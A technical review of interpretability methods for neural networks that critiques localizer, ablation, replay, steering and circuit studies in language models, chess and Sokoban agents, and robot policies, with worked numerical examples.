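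The contrast may be partly responsible. Unlike strings of non-words, sentences have familiar words, a topic and a predictable continuation, as well as grammar. A unit that helped the model process any meaningful text would score highly, and removing it would also harm the model's performance on arithmetic problems written in English.

### Reasoning and social inference

AlKhamissi and colleagues then tried two other contrasts from neuroscience on ten models trained to follow instructions. For reasoning, they compared 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones. For social inference, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an out-of-date photograph, map or sign. Both kinds of story describe something that misrepresents the world, but only the false-belief stories require the reader to think about someone's mind.

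They reported specialised reasoning units in three models and specialised social units in four. The reasoning result looks even weaker given the paper's own scores. The test used mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty, and if the units were specialised, ablating them was expected to lower scores more on harder questions. Phi-3.5-Mini, one of the three models, instead lost 14 points on the easiest questions and under 5 on the hardest. Llama-2-13B, another of the three, scored only 29% before ablation on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, so it had little ability to lose.

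The hard sums used numbers between 100 and 200 and the easy ones used numbers up to 20, so a unit that only responds to three-digit numbers would be classed as a reasoning unit. The social contrast used too few stories. If a unit's average activations on the two kinds of input differ by half a standard deviation, its expected t is about 5.5 with 240 inputs of each kind, but about 1.1 with ten of each. With ten of each, 1% of units with no preference would exceed 2.5 by chance, so many of the top 1% could be false positives. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the small sample may be why the social units were scattered more widely over the layers than the others.

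A larger follow-up, with some of the same researchers, found no clear specialisation. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied the same two contrasts to 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing 15 random sets of units and the 1% of units with the lowest activation. Across three social and three mathematical tests, removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than the controls. On one mathematics test, removing the lowest units did significantly more.

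The results also did not show the second half of a double dissociation. On all three social tests, removing the "mathematics" units reduced the models' accuracy more than removing the "social" units did.

Jamaa and colleagues were surprised by the damage from zeroing the lowest units, because these units should have been the least involved. But coordinates of the running vector can be negative, so if "lowest" meant most negative, some of these units could have been carrying strong signals that zeroing removed. Units with activations close to zero would be a better control.

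### Choosing neurons by their effect

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used much larger samples and a different way of choosing neurons, and found clear separation. The study covered six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters and used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

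Each task consisted of pairs of prompts differing in one detail that changes the answer, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Han and colleagues gave each MLP neuron an attribution score, using its activation on the other prompt as the replacement value. A neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the two prompts and the model's answer is sensitive to that activation.

They kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, and measured the overlap between two sets as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For two sets of 2,000 neurons, that would be about 457 and 117 shared neurons, respectively.

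They then chose neurons using one task and tested the damage on another, for every pair of tasks.

| Domain of the task used to choose the neurons | Accuracy drop on other tasks in that domain | Accuracy drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average damage was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks and accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs, so it dominates the within-domain average. Giving each domain equal weight lowers that average to 19.1%, which is still far above the damage across domains.

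Some of this contrast comes from the method of removal. Han and colleagues ran the model on a prompt from the test task and replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from the other prompt of the pair. Suppose a neuron helps the model read any text and has the same activation on "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Swapping the two values changes nothing, even if the model couldn't do arithmetic without the neuron. The procedure can therefore miss neurons that are necessary in every domain. Zero ablation can detect such neurons, and Han and colleagues report that both it and mean ablation gave results similar to those from swapping activations.

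Similarity between tasks in the same domain could also inflate the damage there. Several of the arithmetic tasks differ only in whether they use two or three numbers, or write them as digits or words. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same layout, in which two solved examples show the possible answers and the model chooses one for a third case. Neurons that help it choose between two displayed answers would look like physical reasoning neurons. In one check, similarity between the prompts' meanings didn't account for all the overlap, but that check could miss a shared method of answering.

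GPT-2 couldn't do the reasoning tasks, and its neurons separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. GPT-2 can represent the meanings of physical and social words, so if the vocabulary of each domain had been enough to separate the three kinds of reasoning, GPT-2 should have shown that separation too.

The result for language seems to contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models could do nothing without their language units, but the two studies removed different units. Comparing a pair such as "the key" and "the keys" isolates grammatical number, so it finds neurons that aren't needed for arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with non-words, which differ in nearly everything that makes text readable. Both sets could reasonably be called language units, but only the narrower set could be removed without harming reasoning.

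The study by Han and colleagues doesn't support the localizer either. A localizer relies on the assumption that the units with the strongest preference for a kind of input matter for the corresponding task. Attribution selects units by their influence on the answer, so it can succeed even if that assumption is false. The studies also used different units, models and tests, any of which might explain why one found specialised social units and the other didn't.

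### Neurons for particular languages

The tasks are easier to match when the function is processing a particular language, because a sentence and its translation have nearly the same content. The usual frequency statistic counts only whether a neuron is active, so it can miss a language-specific neuron that is active in every language but at different levels.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the whole range of activations instead, including negative ones. The table gives the share of tokens at each activation level for an invented neuron whose activation is always positive.

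| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| French | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Spanish | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The overlap between two languages is the sum of the smaller share at each level. French and Spanish overlap by 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.9, while English overlaps with each of them by 0.4. The method splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible, then assigns the neuron to the smaller group. In this example the smaller group is English alone, so the neuron would be a single-language neuron. If the smaller group has more than one language, the neuron is shared. In the main comparisons, the method keeps only neurons whose remaining overlap between the groups is in the lowest 1%.

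The experiments covered seven languages. To ablate a neuron, the researchers replaced its activation with its mean activation in the languages it was not assigned to. They then measured the rise in the model's loss (its prediction error) on text not used to select the neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the neurons assigned only to English raised the loss on English Wikipedia by 1.47. Ablating the English neurons found by two older frequency-based methods made no measurable difference. Some of the new neurons have negative activations that differ between English and other languages, and the older methods treat negative activations as inactivity.

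Averaged over the seven languages, removing the neurons chosen by the new method did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron as removing those chosen by the older, better-known method. That comparison somewhat favors the new method, because it selected fewer neurons (2,972 instead of 4,587) and removing the highest-ranked neurons usually does the most damage. With equal numbers of neurons, the new method's ratio of damage in the target language to damage in other languages was four to eight times the older method's in this model. Its advantage over a newer competing method was much smaller, at 1.1 to 1.9 times.

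Chinese had almost no neurons of its own, and removing those few raised the loss on Chinese by only 0.01. Of the neurons the method associated with Chinese, 93.3% were shared with another language, most often Japanese, which uses many of the same characters. Removing the 232 neurons shared only by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

Wu and colleagues found almost the reverse when they compared only Chinese and English. They used 44 sentences in each language, 32 to select neurons and 12 to test them, in the same 17 models as their work on number neurons. They ranked the neurons by activation times gradient, set the top ones to zero, and subtracted the damage in the other language from the damage in the target one. Three of the models show how much the results varied:

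| Model | Chinese neurons: extra damage to Chinese | English neurons: extra damage to English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.8 | −4.2 |

Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. Removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more in only five, so only those five showed a double dissociation. The interaction was significantly positive in all 17, so reporting it alone would have hidden the fact that 12 models did not show a double dissociation. It was positive even in Llama-3.1-70B, where removing the "English" neurons had a greater measured effect on Chinese than on English.

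The two studies' findings about Chinese can both be correct. A neuron shared by Chinese and Japanese looks specific to Chinese if only Chinese and English are tested. A selective neuron's label depends on the alternatives in the experiment, and adding Japanese changed the label of most of these neurons.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the selection in nine of the models, ranking neurons by how much their activations differed between the languages. The Chinese and English effects were each significant in seven of the nine. With attribution, the Chinese effect had been significant in all nine and the English effect in at most five. The asymmetry therefore disappeared, although Wu and colleagues describe it as reversed. Under both rankings, most models have some neurons whose removal hurts one language more than the other, but whether Chinese looks easier to localise than English depends on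 the ranking.

Each language has only 12 test sentences, so a missing English effect might also reflect a lack of data. That can't easily explain the negative values in the table, which may occur because models use many of their English neurons for other languages too. The study of shared neurons cites earlier evidence that multilingual models may rely on English-centred representations internally.

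### Collapse

Removing a very small number of units can make a whole model fail. When AlKhamissi and colleagues removed 46 language-selective units from Gemma-2B, one in every 800, its score on choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair fell from 81% to 56%, where guessing scores 50%. The model may have lost its ability to process text at all, which would make it fail every other test too, so this result alone doesn't show that the 46 units are the model's grammar.

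Results from the same model hint that such a failure doesn't require selectivity. Removing a random 0.5% of its units lowered its average score by less than a point, but removing a random 1% lowered it by more than nine. The larger drop is an average over three random sets. It would be expected if only one set included a unit that the whole model depends on, although the published averages can't confirm this. With only three sets, a control can easily miss such a unit or give it too much weight.

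Collapse can also look like selective damage, because accuracy has further to fall on some tasks than on others. Suppose a model scores 80% on a grammar test with two options and 40% on an arithmetic test with four. If ablation reduces it to guessing, its scores fall to 50% and 25%. It loses 30 points on grammar and 15 on arithmetic, so the damage seems to be mainly to grammar. Dividing each loss by the difference between the intact score and chance gives 30/30 and 15/15, which shows that the model has lost both abilities completely.

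The best way to rule out a general collapse is to remove fewer units until the model can write fluent text again, and then see which abilities are still impaired. Reading the output also helps. The models that Han and colleagues studied made grammatical errors but could mostly still reason without their language neurons, while removing their physical reasoning neurons led them to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. A general collapse would not produce both patterns.

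The Chinese ablation by Wu and colleagues also passes this test, despite the size of the damage. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, the model could still predict English after losing any useful ability to predict Chinese. The average surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token) rose by 10.7 on a Chinese sentence and by 0.5 on an English one. The correct Chinese tokens became about 44,000 times less probable, while the probability of the correct English tokens fell by less than half.

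Task-selective pruning has the same problem. It removes the neurons that are least selective for a task and checks whether the model can still do it, which tests whether the remaining neurons are sufficient. A neuron that is equally active on mathematics and conversation has a selectivity of zero for mathematics, yet the model may need it for both. If performance collapses after pruning, the cause may be the loss of neurons like this one, so the collapse wouldn't show that mathematics depends on many specialised neurons.

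### Scores that rise after ablation

Ablation can also improve a score. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested social inference with stories in which someone moves an object. In the false-belief stories, a character is absent during the move and should expect to find the object in its old place. In the true-belief stories, the character sees the move. These are the results for Phi-3.5-Mini:

| Units removed | False-belief accuracy | True-belief accuracy |
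|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 86.4% |
| Top 1% of social units | 17.8% | 98.5% |
| Random 1% | 17.8% | 96.9% |

The false-belief column suggests that the ablated model did better on true-belief questions because it had become more biased toward choosing the object's present location. A model that always chose that location would get every true-belief question right and every false-belief question wrong, and the ablated model had moved a long way in that direction. With true-belief questions alone, the improvement could be mistaken for evidence that the social units had been interfering with social inference. Ablating random units had nearly the same effect, so the change had little to do with the social contrast.

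Other increases may be real improvements, because some units work against the correct answer, like the later neurons that oppose a main signal. To separate this from a change in bias, a researcher can balance the test so that each answer is correct equally often, and check whether the model also gets better at rejecting wrong answers. An improvement for only one answer is probably a bias, while an improvement for all of them that doesn't also occur when random units are removed is better evidence that the removed units were reducing accuracy.

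## Recording and ablation in agents that act

Most of the studies so far used inputs that were fixed in advance. An agent that plays a game or controls a robot partly determines its own inputs, because each action changes what it receives next. If an ablation makes a maze-solving agent turn left instead of right, the agent's later inputs change, and so do the activations of units the ablation didn't touch. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes the same difficulty in agents trained to copy an expert. After one mistake, such an agent may face situations the expert never met, so its errors compound.

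An ablation with a small effect at each step can ruin an episode. If it independently changes the action in 2% of states, it will change at least one action in 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% of 100-step episodes. A fall in the agent's total reward shows that the ablated units matter, but not how much they contribute to any one decision.

### Replaying fixed states

To isolate the direct effect of an ablation, a researcher can save every state from the intact agent's run and feed the same states to the damaged network, without carrying out the actions it chooses. If the network has a memory, the saved state has to include it. These are invented averages for one unit's activation:

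| | States from the intact agent's run | States from the damaged agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Damaged network | 2.5 | 6.5 |

Someone who let each agent run and compared the recordings would see only 2.0 and 6.5. Replay divides the difference of 4.5 into two parts:

6.5 − 2.0 = (2.5 − 2.0) + (6.5 − 2.5).

The direct effect is 0.5, and the changed path accounts for the other 4.0. Replaying the damaged agent's states would give a direct effect of 1.5 and a path effect of 3.0, because the ablation has a larger effect in those states. Both divisions are valid, and the result depends on which states the researcher replays.

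Replay can also miss a failure entirely. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) compared a robot policy with a version that received no information about its arm's position. On recorded demonstrations, the two were about equally accurate at every step, since the arm's position could largely be estimated from the camera images. When the version without arm information controlled the robot, it succeeded in 18.2% of episodes on one set of tasks and 2.0% on another. The study then restarted both policies from the same saved moments, some from successful runs and some from failed ones. This can show whether a policy fails even from a good situation or only after its own errors have put it in a bad one.

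Tests over whole episodes have the opposite problem, because the effects of an intervention repeated at every step can accumulate. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a strong, constant change to a robot policy's activations cut task success to as little as 1.8%. A controller that adjusted the change during the episode kept success close to its normal level of about 71%. Some recent studies therefore use both kinds of test. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) compares matched outputs and lets the altered language models keep playing. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) accepts a feature of a robot policy as a mechanism only if it has the same effect in full runs.

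### Intact and damaged controllers

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) recorded the activations of a control policy at every time step of an episode. They trained agents on three tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart, and balancing a pole that starts upright on a cart. The policy network had 400 units in its first hidden layer and 300 in its second.

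They damaged the network by setting a block of neighbouring units to zero for a whole episode, then moved the block along by ten units and repeated the test. The blocks covered between 5% and 90% of a layer. A block covering 30% of the first layer contains 120 of its 400 units, which gives (400 − 120)/10 + 1 = 29 ablations. Successive blocks share 110 of their 120 units, so the 29 tests are far from independent.

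Most of the 29 ablations lowered the reward on both swing-up tasks, though a few had no effect or raised it. None affected the balancing task. In the second layer, removing 30% of the units usually hurt performance badly on the two cart tasks but often had little effect on the pendulum task. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up a pole and the second how to control a cart. One trained agent per task is limited evidence for this, since another training run might have divided these functions differently between the layers.

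They also correlated each unit's activation with the network's output over the episode. On the cart swing-up task, removing units 100–119 strengthened the correlations in the rest of the first layer, and the agent failed. Removing units 270–289 left weak correlations, but the agent failed then too. On the pendulum task, stronger correlations went with higher rewards. The strength of the correlations is therefore not a general sign of damage.

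These correlations are hard to interpret because each damaged agent was recorded on its own episode, along a different path. A first-layer unit computes its activation from the current observation alone, so zeroing its neighbours can't change its response to a given state unless the zeros also enter the layer's normalization. If they don't, any change in the surviving units' activations would come entirely from the different states the agent reached. The correlations could also change because the damaged network outputs different control signals in the same states, and only a replay would separate these causes.

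A map of the activations shows more clearly when an agent fails. Meyes and colleagues used UMAP, as in Meyes's classifier study, but here each point was a time step. On the cart swing-up task, the intact agent's points followed one path during the swing-up and jumped to another as the agent steadied the pole. While it balanced the pole, the points alternated between two paths, one for each direction of the cart. One damaged agent dropped the pole soon after the swing-up, and its points left the normal path at that time. Another agent's pole spun until the end of the episode, and its points formed a ring.

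This network has no memory, so it always gives the same activations for the same observation. The states on the two balancing paths must therefore differ in some way, perhaps in which direction the pole is falling. The researchers, who were surprised by the two paths, suggested that the same state might produce different activations at different times, but that can't happen in this network.

### The cheese channels

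*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When it was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. Three distances, including the one between the cheese and the square where the two routes separate, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

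Mini and colleagues looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16 × 16 grid. They moved the cheese within a maze and found 11 channels whose high activations followed it. To test whether the agent uses these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. The most likely action at the square where the routes separate changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the action mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry other information that affects it.

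This comparison uses a fixed state, so the agent's path can't affect it. Because the network's decision depends only on the current picture, a researcher can also place the agent on every square in turn and calculate its action with and without an edit, which gives a complete map of the edit's direct effects.

Next, they set a single activation in channel 55 to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though it could not be sent everywhere. To measure this, they took the probability of each correct step on the direct path to a target and calculated the geometric mean,

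(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

In small mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave a per-step probability of 0.647 for the direct route to the target, averaged over all target squares. Editing all 11 channels gave 0.695, which would make the direct route (0.695/0.647)²⁰ ≈ 4 times as likely on a 20-step path. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have ways of tracking cheese besides these channels.

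Mini and colleagues calculated how an agent's activations differed with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding an extra copy of it did not change that probability. A signal can evidently be necessary for a choice without the choice becoming more likely in proportion to the signal's strength.

### Look-ahead in chess

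Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network considers future moves internally when used without the search. The network receives one position and gives each legal move a probability. All the tests used single positions, so no ablation could change a later input.

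The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. The "third move" in these puzzles is the player's second, made after the opponent's reply. The network keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about the third move in the vector for that move's destination square.

| Evidence | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
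| A probe predicts the third move's landing square | Recording | 92% accuracy, against 15% in an untrained network |
| One head attends from the first move's landing square to the third's | Recording | The head's largest attention weight in 29.8% of puzzles |
| Replace the activations on the third move's landing square | Intervention | Log odds of the correct move fall by 1.88 on average |
| Set that one attention weight to zero | Intervention | Log odds fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles |
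| Block heads that follow the third piece's movements from reading its landing square | Intervention | Log odds fall by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles |

A fall of 1.88 would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The replacement activations came from the same position with a small change, such as an added pawn, that affected the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker version's. For comparison, the most important of the 61 other squares averaged a fall of only 0.55. (The comparison leaves out the altered square and the first move's landing square.)

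The network seems to use what the piece making the third move could do from its future square. When a rook made that move, blocking the heads that follow rook movements did a lot of damage, while blocking those for other pieces did little. This result, from the last test in the table, is the best evidence against a simpler explanation, for example that the landing square matters because it is a weak point near the king.

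Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead along one line of play in difficult positions. They didn't test whether it compares several lines.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game without being given a model of how moves change the board.

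The first evidence comes from recording. For each square, probes predicted whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and their predictions were much more accurate when based on the network's activations than on the board itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes that grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as they would if the agent were improving a plan.

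To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' vectors to the agent's activations to represent the long route as planned and the short one as unused, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

| Layer | Agent's route: probe / random | Box's route: probe / random |
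|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the representations influence behaviour. But part of the intervention continued at every step, so the success rates don't show how long a single change to the plan would last. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar agent usually returned to a better plan once they stopped intervening.

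In tests of single decisions on harder levels, changing the represented direction of a box changed the action as intended in up to 82.5% of cases, but changing the represented direction of the agent itself did so in at most 20.7%, even though the probe for it was fairly accurate (an F1 score of 72.3%). This may be because the agent's route follows from where the boxes have to go.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found much of the plan in individual channels, which removed the need for probes. They labelled 59 of the 96 channels as carrying the path of a box or of the agent. To ablate a channel, they erased what it had stored from earlier steps and recalculated its value from a single observation. Ablating the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and ablating the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Ablating a random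 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

### How the final move is chosen

A network can represent a plan without searching, that is, without generating several plans and choosing the one with the best predicted outcome. Bush and colleagues saw the agent revise its routes and thought the process resembled a search from both ends. The 2024 study found no representation of a plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in this sense. The weights examined in the 2025 study suggest how it could revise a route without searching. They extend a path one square at a time, spread negative values back from obstacles, and let stronger path segments suppress conflicting ones. A bad route could be suppressed this way without any part of the network estimating how the whole plan would turn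 out.

Even a correct plan may not determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move that Leela would choose after each layer if the later layers added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, the readout from an intermediate layer was the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead found by Jenner and colleagues still worked in these puzzles, and zeroing the same attention weight still made the correct move less likely. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the right move remained the readout until the last feed-forward block.

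Most of the lost solutions were sacrifices, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play had overridden the look-ahead. However, with the same change, the network solved 34.4% of the puzzles in a general set that no layer had solved before. The change may partly work by favouring aggressive moves, which puzzles tend to reward, so the recovery alone doesn't show that it undid a specific override.

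*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) provides similar evidence of a gap between information and action in language models. It altered what models represented about hidden facts in games, such as an opponent's card in a simplified form of poker. This changed the models' actions, but only weakly compared with changing the hidden fact itself. The models may make poor use of their beliefs, or the altered direction may have captured only part of each belief. Changing all the activations that differ between the two situations, at the same point in the game, would help separate these explanations.

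## Decomposing a computation into groups of neurons

The chess and Sokoban studies tested single steps of a computation, such as representing the square where a piece will land. Researchers studying language models have tried to break a whole computation into steps and assign each step to a small group of neurons.

Researchers can decompose a computation into groups of neurons by combining three methods. First, they use attribution scores to shortlist neurons that probably affect the model's answer to a prompt. Top-activating examples or machine-written descriptions then suggest what each neuron responds to, and the researchers group neurons with related responses. Finally, they change the activations of one group at a time. If a group seems to represent Texas, suppressing it should change answers that depend on Texas and leave other answers unchanged.

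### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour. It consists of units, called nodes, and the connections between them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* counts a neuron at two token positions as two nodes, because the neuron may matter at one position but not the other.

Two scores show how well a circuit accounts for the behaviour. Let m be a measure of the output, such as a logit difference. Its value is m(all) in the intact model, m(none) when every node is ablated, m(kept) when only the circuit's nodes are intact, and m(removed) when only the circuit's nodes are ablated. Then

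faithfulness = (m(kept) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none)),

completeness = (m(removed) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none)).

Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the intact model and 1 with every node ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.4, the circuit's completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

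Faithfulness is a graded test of sufficiency, and completeness is a graded test of necessity. A circuit can do well on one and badly on the other:

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| All the neurons that matter | 1 | 0 |
| One of two groups that can each produce the answer alone | 1 | 1 |
| One of two groups that are both needed | 0 | 0 |

Whether a circuit is sufficient depends on what else keeps running. If the nodes are MLP neurons, the attention heads still work normally when the researcher removes every neuron outside the circuit. A faithful circuit of neurons is therefore sufficient only together with the attention heads.

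### Neurons against features on subject-verb agreement

Most earlier circuit research avoided neurons because researchers believed a circuit would need too many of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper from Transluce and Stanford, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B using sentences that require subject-verb agreement. In the simplest of four templates, the model sees "The parents" or "The parent" and has to prefer "are" or "is". A harder template puts another noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers scored the nodes on 300 pairs of sentences for each template and kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. They then set the rest to their mean activations and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs.

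Earlier comparisons built circuits from the output of the feed-forward block, after the projection. Circuits built from MLP neurons, recorded before the projection, were about 100 times smaller. A likely reason is that the projection spreads each neuron's contribution over thousands of output coordinates, so capturing one neuron's effect can take many coordinates.

Even so, neuron circuits remained somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features when the researchers used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between two inputs. A different attribution method, RelP, eliminated this difference. With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness.

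The neurons matched the features even though the comparison favored the features, whose circuits could also include a node for whatever part of the activations the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. But the test pairs followed the same templates as the pairs used for selection, so the 200 neurons may not be enough for agreement in ordinary prose.

### How RelP works

RelP (relevance patching) multiplies the difference in a unit's activation between two inputs by a gradient, as a basic attribution score does. But it calculates the gradient by treating some parts of the network as constant for the given input: the divisor in each normalisation step, the attention weights, and one factor of the smooth function in the feed-forward blocks.

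Llama's smooth function, x·σ(x) with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), shows why this helps. The function reaches its lowest value, −0.28, at x = −1.28, where its gradient is zero. Activation times gradient therefore gives x a score of zero, although setting x to zero would change the output by 0.28. RelP treats σ(−1.28) = 0.22 as a constant and gives x a score of −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is what x contributes to the output.

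Gated blocks need another correction because they multiply two numbers. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the product is 6, and activation times gradient gives each a score of 6. The scores add up to 12, twice the actual output. RelP halves the gradient through the multiplication, so each score becomes 3 and the total is 6.

RelP needs one backward run, compared with ten for integrated gradients in this study. Because RelP treats the attention weights as constants, it misses neurons that matter only because they change where a later head attends. It also ignores the change in the normalisation divisor that accounts for part of self-repair. The researchers therefore used RelP only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits in the unmodified model.

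RelP's advantage was smaller for whole attention heads and MLP blocks. On five tasks from the MIB benchmark, the faithfulness of its circuits differed from 1 by an average of 0.08 across circuit sizes. An older method did equally well, and the average difference for random rankings was 0.74.

The more recent *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns the ranking of components by training. Each training step picks a random circuit size, k, and keeps roughly the k highest-ranked components. It replaces the activations of the others with activations from a different input, then adjusts the ranking to bring the output closer to the original answer. Because k keeps changing, one ranking works for circuits of every size.

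This method is first on MIB's official leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. The score is essentially average faithfulness over circuit sizes, so circuits that matched the intact model perfectly at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, which can happen when they leave out components that work against that answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the logit difference has no upper limit, and add a measure of only whether the right answer stays ahead of the wrong one. Their method is evidently good at finding components that promote an answer, but the leaderboard score doesn't show that it is equally good at finding everything the model does.

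### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Subject-verb agreement can be a single step. To find the steps of a longer computation, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also examined how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might identify Texas and then retrieve Austin, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers kept the 257 neurons whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the model's top five answers. They then read the neurons' machine-written descriptions and chose by hand 23 neurons whose descriptions were especially meaningful. These 23 fell into six groups.

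| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

Each group was tested by multiplying all its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When the Texas group was suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin. This is good evidence for Texas as an intermediate step, because if the model linked Dallas directly to Austin, suppressing that link would probably not make it name another state's capital.

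The other groups match their labels less closely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The researchers already had six categories in mind from an earlier study of another model, and they left out 234 of the 257 neurons. The scaling test is also easier to pass than removal, because scaling a neuron by −4 can push it well outside its normal range.

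They tested one of the "say a capital" neurons on 50 questions of this kind. Scaling its activation by factors from 0 to 2 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of them. The neuron's role therefore extends beyond the Dallas question, though all 50 questions had the same form.

Choosing and grouping neurons by hand doesn't scale, and the paper says that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, automates the descriptions. It also traced which earlier tokens caused the strongest activations of 128 random neurons from each layer of the same model. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers, so the words next to a strong activation can be a poor guide to what caused it.

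### The 28 addition neurons

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a computation that Llama-3.1-8B uses for several tasks. For example, when asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds six and eight to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months and weekdays in a circle, which it could have moved around to find the answer.

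They located the addition by swapping information between prompts. They used training to find a few directions in the model's running vector that carry the starting month. Suppose one prompt asks for six months after October and another for two months after April. Copying only the October part into the second prompt should change its answer to December, two months after October. Just before the feed-forward block in layer 18, swaps like this had the predicted effect more than 95% of the time. Just after that block, the success rate for months was about 80 percentage points lower, but swapping the directions that carry the resulting month worked almost every time. The block therefore seems to combine the two inputs into a result.

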